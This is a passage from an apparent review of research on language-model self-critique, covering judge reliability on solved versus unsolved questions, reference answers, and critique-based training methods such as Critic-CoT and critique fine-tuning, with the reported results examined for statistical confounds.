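Whether a better critic can improve its own answers also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that tasks that models solved more often were also easier for them to judge. But the gain from judging their own answers was small on every task and had essentially no relation to how often models solved that task. The gains were larger for maths, Sudoku and logical satisfiability than for tests of knowledge, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one.

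Song and colleagues saw this most clearly on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen2's accuracy rose from 6.5% for the smallest model to 41.5% for the largest, but filtering changed it by less than one point at every size. The result was different on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where filtering raised the largest Qwen2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing, and the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters lost accuracy, even though Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle.

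Factual tasks can nevertheless show a strong correlation between performance and critique. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how accurately 14 models described subjects in Chinese with how well they located false details in other Chinese texts. To measure accuracy, they split each description into single facts and checked these against a reference. To measure critique, they planted errors in real passages and had each model quote the wrong words. In one of their English examples, an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 became a Norwegian duo formed in 1985.

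The correlation was 0.83, with a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.95. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and such a wide range of general ability tends to produce a high correlation between any two tests. Qiu and colleagues suggest that both tasks draw on the model's memory of facts. A model that knows the duo is Israeli can include that in a description and notice when someone else gets it wrong.

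If they are right, shared knowledge would strengthen the correlation and limit what self-critique can achieve. A model that believes the duo is Norwegian would write the error and then approve it. A critic with different knowledge or access to web search could catch it. In a separate test on five Qwen3 models, search results improved the models' ability to detect, locate and correct planted errors, generally more than reasoning at length did.

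The correlation may not extend to errors that don't depend on memory. Qiu and colleagues also planted mistakes in records of AI agents at work, such as a tool call that searches for flights to Berlin when the user asked for Paris. To find these mistakes, a critic has to follow the record rather than recall facts. On the Chinese records, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict 64.6% of the time, while the other 13 models scored between 45.6% and 54.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had scored 68.6% on the Chinese factual texts but scored 50.0% on these records, the same as it would get on a balanced test by giving the same verdict every time.

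## Comparisons within one model, question by question

The item claim is that a model judges better on the questions it can solve. A correlation across models can't test this, because it uses only one solving score and one critique score per model. In the invented example below, two models each solve 60 of 100 questions. Each also judges someone else's answer to every question and gets 70 verdicts right.

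| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Solved and judged correctly | 55 | 42 |
| Solved but misjudged | 5 | 18 |
| Judged correctly but not solved | 15 | 28 |
| Neither | 25 | 12 |

Model C's verdicts are right on 92% of the questions it solved and 38% of the ones it didn't. Model D's are right on 70% of each group. The two models would be at the same point on a chart of critique against solving. Critique and solving could even correlate perfectly across many models if every model, like Model D, were equally accurate on the questions it solved and the ones it didn't.

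### How difficulty can mimic a link

A pattern like Model C's still doesn't prove that being able to solve a question helps a model judge answers to it. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. A model solves 90% of the easy ones and gives the right verdict on 90%. On the hard ones, it solves 30% and gives the right verdict on 60%. Within each half, solving a question and judging answers to it correctly are unrelated. Overall, the model's verdicts are right on 82.5% of the questions it solved and 63.8% of those it didn't, a correlation of 0.21, because most of the questions it solved were easy.

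Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, found a relation of this kind in Google's PaLM-2 models, whose critiques were least accurate on the questions where the models were least certain. To measure how uncertain a model was about a question, they sampled 64 answers and divided the count of the second most common answer by the count of the most common. If a model answered the gift-bag problem with 18 dollars 30 times and 24 dollars 27 times, the ratio would be 0.9, which means the model was very uncertain. The paper's benchmark is also called CriticBench, but it is separate from the one by Lin, Gou and colleagues.

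Luo and colleagues conclude that when a question is hard to answer, answers to it are also hard to judge. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2025) reports the same for maths problems. Both findings fit the item claim and the difficulty explanation equally well.

Difficulty may affect only how verifiers judge right answers. Zhou and colleagues analysed their 15 verifiers problem by problem and found that they accepted more of the right answers to easier problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they rejected. Wrong answers are therefore a fairer test of the item claim, because if a model rejects more of them on questions it can solve, difficulty is less likely to be the reason.

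How well a model critiques its own answers also depends on the source of the error. Larger PaLM-2 models were better at judging their own answers to GSM8K problems, but on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, models of every size did little better than guessing. Luo and colleagues suggest that a misconception affects both the model's answer and its check of that answer, whereas the model may not repeat an arithmetic mistake when it checks.

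Luo and colleagues also built a filter called self-check. When a model's certainty on a question is below a threshold, the filter takes 64 sampled answers and discards those the model rejects before a majority vote. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT, from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM-2 and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4. The filter is applied to the questions where the critic is weakest, but those are also the questions where removing a few answers can change the vote. GPT-4's gain is only about five problems out of 1,319, and Luo and colleagues did not compare the filter with a larger vote that used the same number of model calls.

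### Choosing between two answers to one question

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had a model choose between two of its own answers to the same question, so knowing that the question was hard didn't help. They trained their models to write critiques, so their results don't cover prompt-only self-critique. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Four other tasks, including addition and logical satisfiability, had answers that a program could check.

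They compared three measures of answer quality:

- Generation is the average quality of a single answer.
- Discrimination is the average quality when the model picks from two answers the one it considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- Critique is the average quality when the model criticises both answers, a person or program checks the criticisms, and the answer with the less serious confirmed flaw wins.

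The gaps are the differences between these measures. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. Two independent attempts will both be right 36% of the time, and exactly one will be right 48%. If the model picks the right one in three quarters of those mixed pairs, discrimination is 36 + 36 = 72%, which is 12 points above generation. If its critiques lead to the right choice in only 65% of mixed pairs, critique is about 67%. The 5-point gap between discrimination and critique represents errors that the model can detect but can't explain.

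Discrimination and critique both beat generation except on tasks the models couldn't do at all. Discrimination also beat critique on summaries and satisfiability, and the gap for summaries was about the same in small and large models. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques.

The gap has other possible causes. A model may have learned to recognise a careless annotator's writing style, which would help it pick the better summary without finding any flaw. But the outside check throws out invalid objections, which helps the critique measure. This may be why critique beat discrimination on addition and on questions about a text. Saunders and colleagues show that a model can judge its answers to a question it only sometimes gets right, but their measure can't detect good judgement when both answers are equally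 bad.

### Producing an answer without recognising one

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue that models can produce work they don't understand, while people usually need to understand something before they can produce it. The paper compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as dialogue, summaries and common sense. For each task, the models wrote an answer, which people rated, and separately chose the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. On 7, this was true of both models.

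GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how plausible the wrong options were. On news summaries, it always chose correctly when the alternatives were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high in both cases.

In a further test, the models answered questions about text that they had written and people had approved. They often made mistakes. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

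The paradox compares models with people, so it doesn't mean that models write answers better than they judge them. Writing is also more forgiving, because any acceptable answer counts, while choosing from a list allows only one. The first test compares averages over whole datasets, so it has the same limitation as a comparison across models. Models' answers to questions about their own text come closer to testing the claim about individual questions, and they show that a model can write a good answer and still misread it.

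CriticBench counts such mismatches directly. Lin and colleagues sorted its questions by whether each model solved the question, correctly judged a given answer, and corrected that answer. Every model had a sizeable group of questions on which it judged the answer correctly but failed at the other two tasks. Models also misjudged answers to some questions that they could solve and correct. Larger models were more consistent across the three tasks. Lin and colleagues interpret the first group as a sign that models have knowledge they don't express in their answers.

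Luck could account for much of this. A verdict has only two possible values, so a guess is often right, and Model D has 28 questions in this group even though its judging is unrelated to its solving. Consistency can also rise without a stronger link between solving and judging. If the two are independent, a model that solves 40% of questions and judges 60% correctly will succeed at both or fail at both on 48% of them, and a model that solves 75% and judges 85% correctly will do so on 67.5%. Lin and colleagues would need to compare the overlap with these chance levels to show that larger models really are more consistent.

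The same caution applies to evidence that judging is easier than solving. In *Hard2Verify*, three frontier models checked their own solutions to advanced maths problems step by step. On nearly every problem, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. But when a solution is mostly wrong, a model can judge most steps correctly just by rejecting nearly all of them, as with GPT-4's verdicts on graph colourings.

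### Recalling and recognising facts

A more controlled approach is to follow one model as it learns something. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one. The questions stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain a change in accuracy.

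All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. For a while, a model could judge answers to questions it almost never answered correctly. The gap usually closed with more training. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

After training on text that changed a fact by naming a new cure, the models gave the new cure when asked, but they accepted both the old and the new as correct. The training text never stated that the old cure was wrong. Such a model can give the right answer and also approve a wrong one, which is the mismatch Lin and colleagues found in CriticBench.

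Newer models show similar patterns on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning didn't close the gap. The models were also more likely to accept a wrong song for a US music chart position if it had held that position in a neighbouring week.

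A critic with GPT 5.4's acceptance rates would raise a solver's accuracy from 50% to 87%, according to the filtering formula. This holds only if GPT 5.4 can reject its own wrong scores as easily as the altered ones in the test, which is doubtful because it would check them against the same faulty memory that produced them. Song and colleagues found that filtering Qwen2's own answers to factual questions changed accuracy by less than a point. A model's ability to recognise a fact that someone else supplies is therefore poor evidence that it can correct its own recall.

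### Judges on questions they can't answer

Many researchers now use language models to grade other models' answers, which has prompted larger tests of the item claim. The claim matters even more for self-critique. A model's own answer is wrong when it has failed to solve the question, so if models are worse at judging answers to questions they fail to solve, self-critique is least reliable on wrong answers, where it is most needed.

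In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judges on answers by three weaker models. Their largest dataset had 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On that dataset, every judge's F1 was 32 to 56 points higher on the questions it had solved than on those it had not.

As with GPT-5 on MATH, the mix of right and wrong answers could explain much of this difference. F1 here counts right answers as the positive class, so a judge that accepted every answer would score 79 on solved questions if 65% of the answers to them were right, and 26 on unsolved questions if 15% were right. The judges did accept too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share they labelled correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

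Lin, Wei and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation between solving and judging, controlling for whether the answer being judged was right. The correlation was below 0.3 for 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never reached 0.5. They conclude that a model's judging is largely independent of its solving. Across models, however, better solvers were generally better judges on the same data.

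That conclusion is too strong. On MMLU-Pro, the partial correlation was positive for all 11 judges and averaged 0.23. If a judge solves 70% of questions and gives the right verdict on 75%, a correlation of 0.23 means its verdicts are right on about 82% of the questions it solved and 60% of those it didn't. This difference is substantial, but it doesn't confirm the item claim either, because the calculation doesn't control for difficulty. In the example of easy and hard questions, difficulty alone produced a correlation of 0.21.

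Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *No Free Labels* (2025). Six models answered 200 questions in maths, reasoning and finance, and human annotators marked the answers using solutions that people had written or corrected. Five of the models then judged the answers. The table shows how closely four of these judges agreed with the annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly ("solved") from the rest, and shows the effect of adding a reference answer to the prompt.

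| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, human reference | Unsolved, no reference | Unsolved, judge's own answer | Unsolved, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Without a reference answer, three of the four judges agreed with the annotators much less on questions the judges themselves had failed than on those they had solved. The fourth, Yi, did no better on the questions it had solved. Difficulty could again explain part of the drop. The judges also seem to have graded their own answers, which could contribute to the drop because a judge that tends to approve its own answers will usually grade them correctly on questions it solved and incorrectly on questions it failed.

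On very hard questions, some judges can't tell right answers from wrong ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports verdicts close to chance on Humanity's Last Exam and attributes this to a lack of subject knowledge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) had one model question another about its answers to 513 multiple-choice questions from the same test. When the models were Claude Sonnet and Haiku, 32.1% of wrong first answers and 25.0% of right ones passed unchanged. With a GPT and a Gemini model, 36.9% of wrong first answers and 73.5% of right ones did, so some judges can still tell right from wrong on hard questions.

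### What a reference answer changes

Supplying a reference answer is a better test than sorting questions by whether the judge solved them, because it changes the judge's information while keeping the question and the answer being judged the same. With a human reference, GPT-4o's agreement on the questions it had failed rose from 0.21 to 0.67, above its level on the questions it had solved. GPT-4o had therefore judged those answers poorly because it lacked the solution, not because they were too difficult to judge.

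This result is the best evidence here for the item claim, but it supports only a modest version. Not knowing the solution makes a model's verdicts worse, although the invented facts show that a model can sometimes recognise an answer it can't produce. Giving the judge a reference answer also changes the task, because the judge can compare two answers instead of looking for an error. The result doesn't show that a better solver would write better criticism.

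A reference has to be correct to help a judge. On questions it had answered wrongly, GPT-4o judged almost no better when given its own answer as the reference. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of 40 reference answers written by GPT-4 for MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3. With good references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the annotators more than GPT-4o did with model-written references. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that references substantially improved weaker judges on tasks without a single correct answer.

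When Lin, Wei and colleagues gave judges their own answers as references, the partial correlation between solving and judging rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. This is expected because the prompt makes the judge act as a critic that solves the question again and compares results. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved verdicts only for judges that solved more than half of the questions. Weaker judges would often have been comparing a right answer with their own wrong one.

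Giving a model a reference answer doesn't fully stop it from grading by its own beliefs. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced the reference answer with a different name and told the judges to grade against it. Some judges still marked an answer wrong when it matched the reference.

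## Training experiments: teaching critique and measuring solving

Training experiments change how well a model can criticise, which none of the comparisons so far did. They can therefore test the transfer claim, that learning to criticise makes a model better at solving problems.

### How Critic-CoT builds its training data

Zheng and colleagues wanted thousands of step-by-step critiques without paying people to write them, so they used answer keys to choose among critiques written by models. One model writes a solution in numbered steps, and a critic marks each step correct or incorrect. If the critic finds an error, it stops there and rewrites the solution from that step onwards. A program then keeps the critique in only two cases:

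- The solution was wrong, the critic found an error, and the rewritten solution reaches the right answer.
- The solution was right, and the critic accepted every step.

In all other cases the critic tries again, up to 16 times.

In the first training stage, Llama-3-70B was trained on critiques written by GPT-4 Turbo. For GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo critiqued solutions by GPT-3.5. For MATH, it critiqued GPT-4 solutions from an existing collection with step labels. When a MATH solution was wrong, the prompt included a reference solution and a hint that there could be a mistake. When the solution was right, the prompt included a statement that it was correct. GPT-4 Turbo then deleted phrases that mentioned the hints from its critiques.

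In the second stage, this trained Llama criticised its own solutions, up to five right and five wrong per problem, and GPT-4 Turbo criticised those where Llama repeatedly failed. Zheng and colleagues then trained the original Llama on the data from both stages, which came to 126,362 examples for GSM8K and 188,455 for MATH.

The rule checks only whether the revised solution is correct, not whether the critique found the real error. One of the paper's examples, from the MATH test problems, asks for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. Such a sum is always a multiple of 3. The model correctly wrote that the cube's root must then be a multiple of 3, but it overlooked 3 itself and chose 6, which gives 216. The critique rejected the true statement about the root and never reached the real mistake in the next step. The revision went through the cubes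 in order and found the right answer, 27. Zheng and colleagues present this as a successful correction, and their rule would have kept the critique.

Human reviewers also checked 100 critiques of wrong solutions from each data set. About 85% identified the first wrong step and why it was wrong, so roughly one in seven critiques of wrong solutions in the training data was faulty.

### What the trained model gained

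At test time, the trained model can use its critiques to refine or filter solutions. When refining, it critiques a solution, rewrites it from the first faulty step and checks it again, for up to eight rounds, after which it can start over from the original solution. When filtering, it discards any solution with a step marked incorrect before a majority vote.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column comes from a separate training run on fewer problems, which left all 5,000 MATH test problems for evaluation.

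| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH500 | MATH, 5,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, first answer | 89.6 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Trained, first answer | 91.7 | 57.6 | 56.2 |
| Trained, refined | 93.3 | 57.8 | 56.6 |
| Untrained, vote of 96 | 94.1 | 62.2 | 63.5 |
| Trained, vote of 96 | 94.8 | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| Trained, filtered vote of 96 | 95.4 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Untrained, vote of 512 | – | 63.4 | 64.3 |
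| Trained, vote of 512 | – | 65.4 | 64.4 |
| Trained, filtered vote of 512 | – | 68.4 | 66.4 |

Training raised the accuracy of the model's first answers, given before any critique, by 2.1 points on GSM8K and 7.2 on MATH500. This is the paper's main evidence for transfer from critique to solving. On the 5,000 problems, however, training raised the accuracy of first answers by 5.2 points but that of a vote over 512 answers by only 0.1. Training seems mostly to have made the model more likely to give, on the first attempt, the answer that was already its most common.

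Filtering improved accuracy, even compared with a larger plain vote that used more computation. On MATH500, the filtered vote of 96 samples scored 66.6% using about 61,000 tokens per problem, while the plain vote of 512 samples scored 65.4% using about 152,000.

Refining added only 0.2 points on MATH500, or one problem, because the model spoiled almost as many right answers as it corrected wrong ones. Counts reconstructed from the published percentages show that the critic objected to 158 wrong answers and about 70 right ones. After seven rounds, the model had corrected 29 of the wrong answers and spoiled 28 of the right ones. On GSM8K, the critic objected to 64 wrong answers and 56 right ones, and the model corrected 32 and spoiled only 11. On these easier problems, the model usually returned to the right answer even after a mistaken objection. Its CL of 99% and CS of 29% on GSM8K were enough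 to improve on a starting accuracy of 91.7%, a level at which untrained models tend to lose accuracy.

### Do the two abilities reinforce each other?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that critique and solving "mutually reinforce" each other. They also trained versions of the model with parts of the data removed, which test that conclusion better than the overall gain does. The table gives error-detection F1 and first-answer accuracy, both in percent.

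| Training data | GSM8K: F1 | GSM8K: first answer | MATH500: F1 | MATH500: first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Critic-CoT | 55.7 | 91.7 | 69.7 | 57.6 |
| Critiques only | 40.2 | 91.2 | 71.5 | 52.8 |
| Revisions only | 16.6 | 92.0 | 61.2 | 55.4 |
| First stage only | 42.0 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 53.2 |
| Second stage only | 33.3 | 90.5 | 58.2 | 57.2 |
| Step labels without reasoning | 34.1 | 88.0 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
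| One verdict without reasoning | 44.4 | 87.7 | 53.3 | 51.8 |

On GSM8K, the version trained only on revisions was the worst critic and the best solver. On MATH500, the best critic was a middling solver. Across the seven versions, the correlation between F1 and first-answer accuracy was −0.13 on GSM8K and 0.33 on MATH500. Seven versions are too few to rule out a link, but these results don't suggest a strong one.

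The revisions are corrected solutions, so training on them is close to ordinary maths training. Training on revisions alone raised first-answer accuracy more than training on critiques alone, by 0.8 points on GSM8K and 2.6 on MATH500. Those differences amount to 11 and 13 problems and could be chance. Adding critiques to the revisions changed accuracy by −0.3 points on GSM8K and +2.2 on MATH500. Training on critiques alone beat no training by 1.6 and 2.4 points, so some skill may transfer from critiquing to solving. But most of the improvement doesn't seem to require learning to criticise.

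To test whether the model simply learned maths from GPT-4 Turbo, Zheng and colleagues trained a second model on GPT-4 Turbo's solutions. Its first answers scored 90.7% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH500, compared with 91.7% and 57.6% for Critic-CoT. But the second model was trained on one solution per problem, and Critic-CoT on about 16 examples per problem, so Critic-CoT's higher scores could come from the kind of training data, the amount, or both.

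The gains from training on MATH extended beyond maths. The model's first answers solved 84.1% of 164 programming problems, up from 76.2%, and its score on AGIEval, a collection of standardised exams, rose from 56.6% to 59.8%. When the model was trained on GSM8K, its AGIEval score fell to 54.7%. Zheng and colleagues report the comparison model's scores only on the two maths tests, so it isn't clear whether training on ordinary solutions would have transferred as well.

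### Reasoned critiques and bare verdicts

The last two versions in the table relate to the paper's other claim, that basic self-critique is too simple. One learned to label each step without explaining the label, and the other learned to give a single verdict on the whole solution. According to the paper, the full critic's verdicts were right 92.3% of the time on GSM8K and 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 88.0% and 63.0% for the single-verdict critic.

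The true gap is probably smaller. The single-verdict critic's precision, recall and starting accuracy, all from the same table in the paper, imply that its verdicts were right about 91.1% and 67.1% of the time. The same calculation closely reproduces the published figures for the other two critics. Each critic also judged its own model's answers, and more of the full model's answers were correct. The full model's critic would have had a verdict accuracy of 91.7% on GSM8K if it had accepted every answer, almost as high as the 92.3% it reached.

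Reasoning made the critic more likely to reject both wrong and right answers. On MATH500, the full critic rejected 74% of wrong answers and about 28% of right ones, while the single-verdict critic rejected 39% of wrong answers and about 7% of right ones. Both critics had a d′ of about 1.2, so by this measure they told right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but the full critic had a lower threshold for rejecting an answer.

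A lower threshold for rejecting answers is still useful for filtering, because rejecting a right answer does little harm if other samples give the same answer. On MATH500, filtering with the full critic raised the accuracy of a vote over 96 answers by 2.0 points, while filtering with the single-verdict critic didn't raise it at all. The single-verdict critic, which has the higher threshold, was better for refining, with a gain of 1.8 points compared with 0.2 for the full critic.

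These comparisons keep the training and remove the reasoning. Judging the paper's criticism of prompts would also require testing Llama-3-70B without this training on the same step-by-step critique prompt, and neither the main results nor the appendix includes that test. The closest substitute is the version trained only on revisions, which saw no critiques during that training. When it refined its answers, its score fell from 92.0% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 55.4% to 49.8% on MATH500. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the base model's critique remains weak, but the training on revisions may have weakened the model's critique.

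### Rewarding verdicts instead of answers

Removing the teacher allows a cleaner comparison of the two kinds of training, because the model can't copy a stronger model's maths. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average responses more likely.

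Two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models trained for 1,000 steps on the same collection of about 17,000 maths problems. One copy earned a reward for each right answer. The other earned a reward for each correct verdict on its own answers. It first solved problems without reward, and a program checked its answers against the key, dropped problems on which every attempt had failed, and picked equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The model then wrote its own reasoning about each selected answer before giving a verdict, without having seen any example critiques.

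The table shows the average accuracy on six maths tests when both copies solved problems directly, along with the average length of their responses.

| Model size | Trained to solve: accuracy | Trained to judge: accuracy | Trained to solve: tokens | Trained to judge: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

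On average, training only on verdicts worked about as well as training on solving, but the differences were larger on individual tests. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.7% after training on verdicts and 70.9% after training on solving. On AIME 2025, it scored 11.7% after training on verdicts and 18.1% after training on solving.

The tie is more impressive the more training on solving improved the models, and the paper gives little information about that. It reports solving accuracy before training only for the smallest model, as a majority vote over 32 answers on four of the tests. On MATH500, that vote scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training on solving and 55.2% after training on verdicts. Averaged over the four tests, the scores were 23.1%, 23.4% and 25.1%. Training on solving hardly improved this model's vote, so matching it was not difficult. For the two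 larger models, a tie could mean that both kinds of training worked or that neither did much.

The shorter responses have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with better judgement checks its work only when there is reason to, and so wastes fewer words. But without token counts for the untrained models, the difference could also be due to training on solving making responses longer. They tested error correction more directly by having GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model then continued from those steps. The copy trained on verdicts recovered much more often than the copy trained on solving, which did only slightly better than the untrained model.

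Chen and colleagues report that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve doesn't improve judging. They tested judging on solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model size | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
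| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The two smaller models show the asymmetry. The largest does not, because training on solving improved its verdicts by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training on verdicts. The asymmetry may therefore be due to the smaller models' size, or to how little they learned from training on solving. Chen and colleagues' plots of models judging their own answers during training also show the asymmetry, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

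The better judgement had some practical value. The smallest model, after training on verdicts, gained an average of 1.5 points of accuracy over four tests when it used its own verdicts to adjust a majority vote. With the same method, the untrained copy and the copy trained on solving each lost nearly a point. More than half of the total gain came from AIME 2025, where the gain was one question out of 30.

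Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone in two of the three models. Alternating between solving and judging phases gave averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, 0.9 to 2.5 points above training on solving alone. Mixing both rewards into every training step did not help reliably, and lowered the largest model's average to 37.2%.

### When the labels come from the answer key

Even with no teacher, these results don't show that skill at criticism improved solving. The program uses the reference answer to decide whether a verdict is correct, so a reward for a correct verdict also carries information about the solution. A model can earn that reward by solving the problem again and comparing answers, in which case training on verdicts is effectively training on solving.

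The earlier formulas for a critic that re-solves the problem make this concrete. If it solves a share q of problems, and two wrong attempts agree with probability m, then with equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge, its share of correct verdicts is:

verdict accuracy = [q + 1 − (1 − q) × m] / 2

If m is 20%, a model that solves 60% of problems gives the right verdict 76% of the time. If it learns to solve 80%, it gives the right verdict 88% of the time. A model could therefore raise its reward substantially just by getting better at maths, so the training would encourage that. Both copies in Chen and colleagues' experiment learned from the same answer key, which makes their similar results less surprising.

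Re-solving can't be the whole explanation. The smallest model's verdict accuracy rose by 16.7 points, while its majority-vote accuracy rose by only about 2. By the formula, that gain in solving would raise verdict accuracy by little more than a point. The model must have learned something specific to judging, even if that was partly how to give a usable verdict or how often to object. But practice with the problems might have raised solving accuracy while this other skill raised verdict accuracy, without either gain causing the other.

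The answer key has even more influence in Critic-CoT, because GPT-4 Turbo could read a full reference solution while criticising wrong MATH solutions. Llama was then trained on text that often contained the key steps of that solution. The version trained only on revisions is fairly close to a comparison model that learned the same maths without the criticism, and it solved GSM8K problems slightly better than the full model.

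### Imitating critiques instead of solutions

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) ran a better-matched comparison in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. They used 50,000 questions, about two thirds of them on maths, with answers taken from educational websites and cleaned up by language models. By one estimate, more than half of the answers contained errors, although GPT-4o judged 56% of the final set correct. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer without a reference solution, and they trained a model to produce the critique from the question and answer. At test time, the model solved problems directly.

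The comparison models were also trained on 50,000 examples. They learned to imitate either the original answers, a subset of those answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, or new answers that GPT-4o wrote to the same questions. The last is the most important control because it uses the same teacher model as the critique training. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six maths tests.

| Training material | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
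|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 37.4 | 20.3 |
| Original answers | 35.1 | 20.2 | 16.1 |
| Answers GPT-4o approved | 40.4 | 38.2 | 21.8 |
| Answers GPT-4o wrote | 50.4 | 36.8 | 24.0 |
| Critiques GPT-4o wrote | 57.1 | 48.6 | 27.5 |

Training on critiques gave the best results for all three models. Critiques also tend to be longer than answers, so Wang and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with critiques about as long as ordinary training answers. The model's average fell to 55.2%, still well above 50.4%. Training on critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, slightly more than training on GPT-4o's own answers, so a stronger teacher's knowledge of maths doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage.

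This is better evidence than Critic-CoT's that training on critiques can improve solving. It is less clear that the models became better critics, because Wang and colleagues never measured the accuracy of the models' critiques. Critique training could have an advantage because the model studies the same material without practising a new way to write solutions. A model that imitates solutions also takes on their style, which can replace a better method it already had. Training on the original answers lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on GSM8K from 91.6% to 77.4%, and even training on GPT-4o's answers lowered it to 90.0%.

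Training on 50,000 critiques made the model a much better solver, but self-critique did not improve its scores on MATH. Wang and colleagues had it critique its own solution and try again, up to eight times, until it judged the solution correct. This scored 77.9%, 75.8% and 74.6% at three levels of randomness, compared with 78.8%, 77.5% and 75.2% for answering once. The model overlooked errors and rejected correct solutions.

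A later replication found much smaller benefits. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied critique fine-tuning to Qwen2.5-7B, and its score on eight tests rose from 32.0% to 34.8%. Wang and colleagues had found a rise of 11 points on six tests. Critique fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a newer reasoning model, from 53.2% to 54.2%, while ordinary training on solutions raised it to 56.3%. The replication used sets of 4,000 problems, so the smaller gain may reflect the amount or choice of data.

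### Using critiques to find better solutions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used critiques differently in a method called Critique-GRPO. The model attempts a problem several times. If every attempt fails, a critic, usually GPT-4o, explains what went wrong and the model revises its answers. Training then reinforces successful revisions as if the model had written them in response to the question alone. The model learns to solve problems that it could previously solve only with help, but it never practises writing critiques.

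The controls were two versions of ordinary GRPO, which used the same reinforcement learning without critiques. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.2% and 42.7% on the eight tests with the controls and 47.1% with Critique-GRPO. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.8% and 64.5% with the controls and 68.3% with Critique-GRPO.

Critiques on their own contributed little to the difference. Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method to Qwen2.5-7B one at a time, starting from the better control, which scored 42.7%. Critiques and one random revision added 0.6 points, and selecting better revisions added another 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from changing the training formula to give more weight to words the model would have been unlikely to write. That change probably depends on having good revisions to learn from, so the effects of the parts can't be fully separated.

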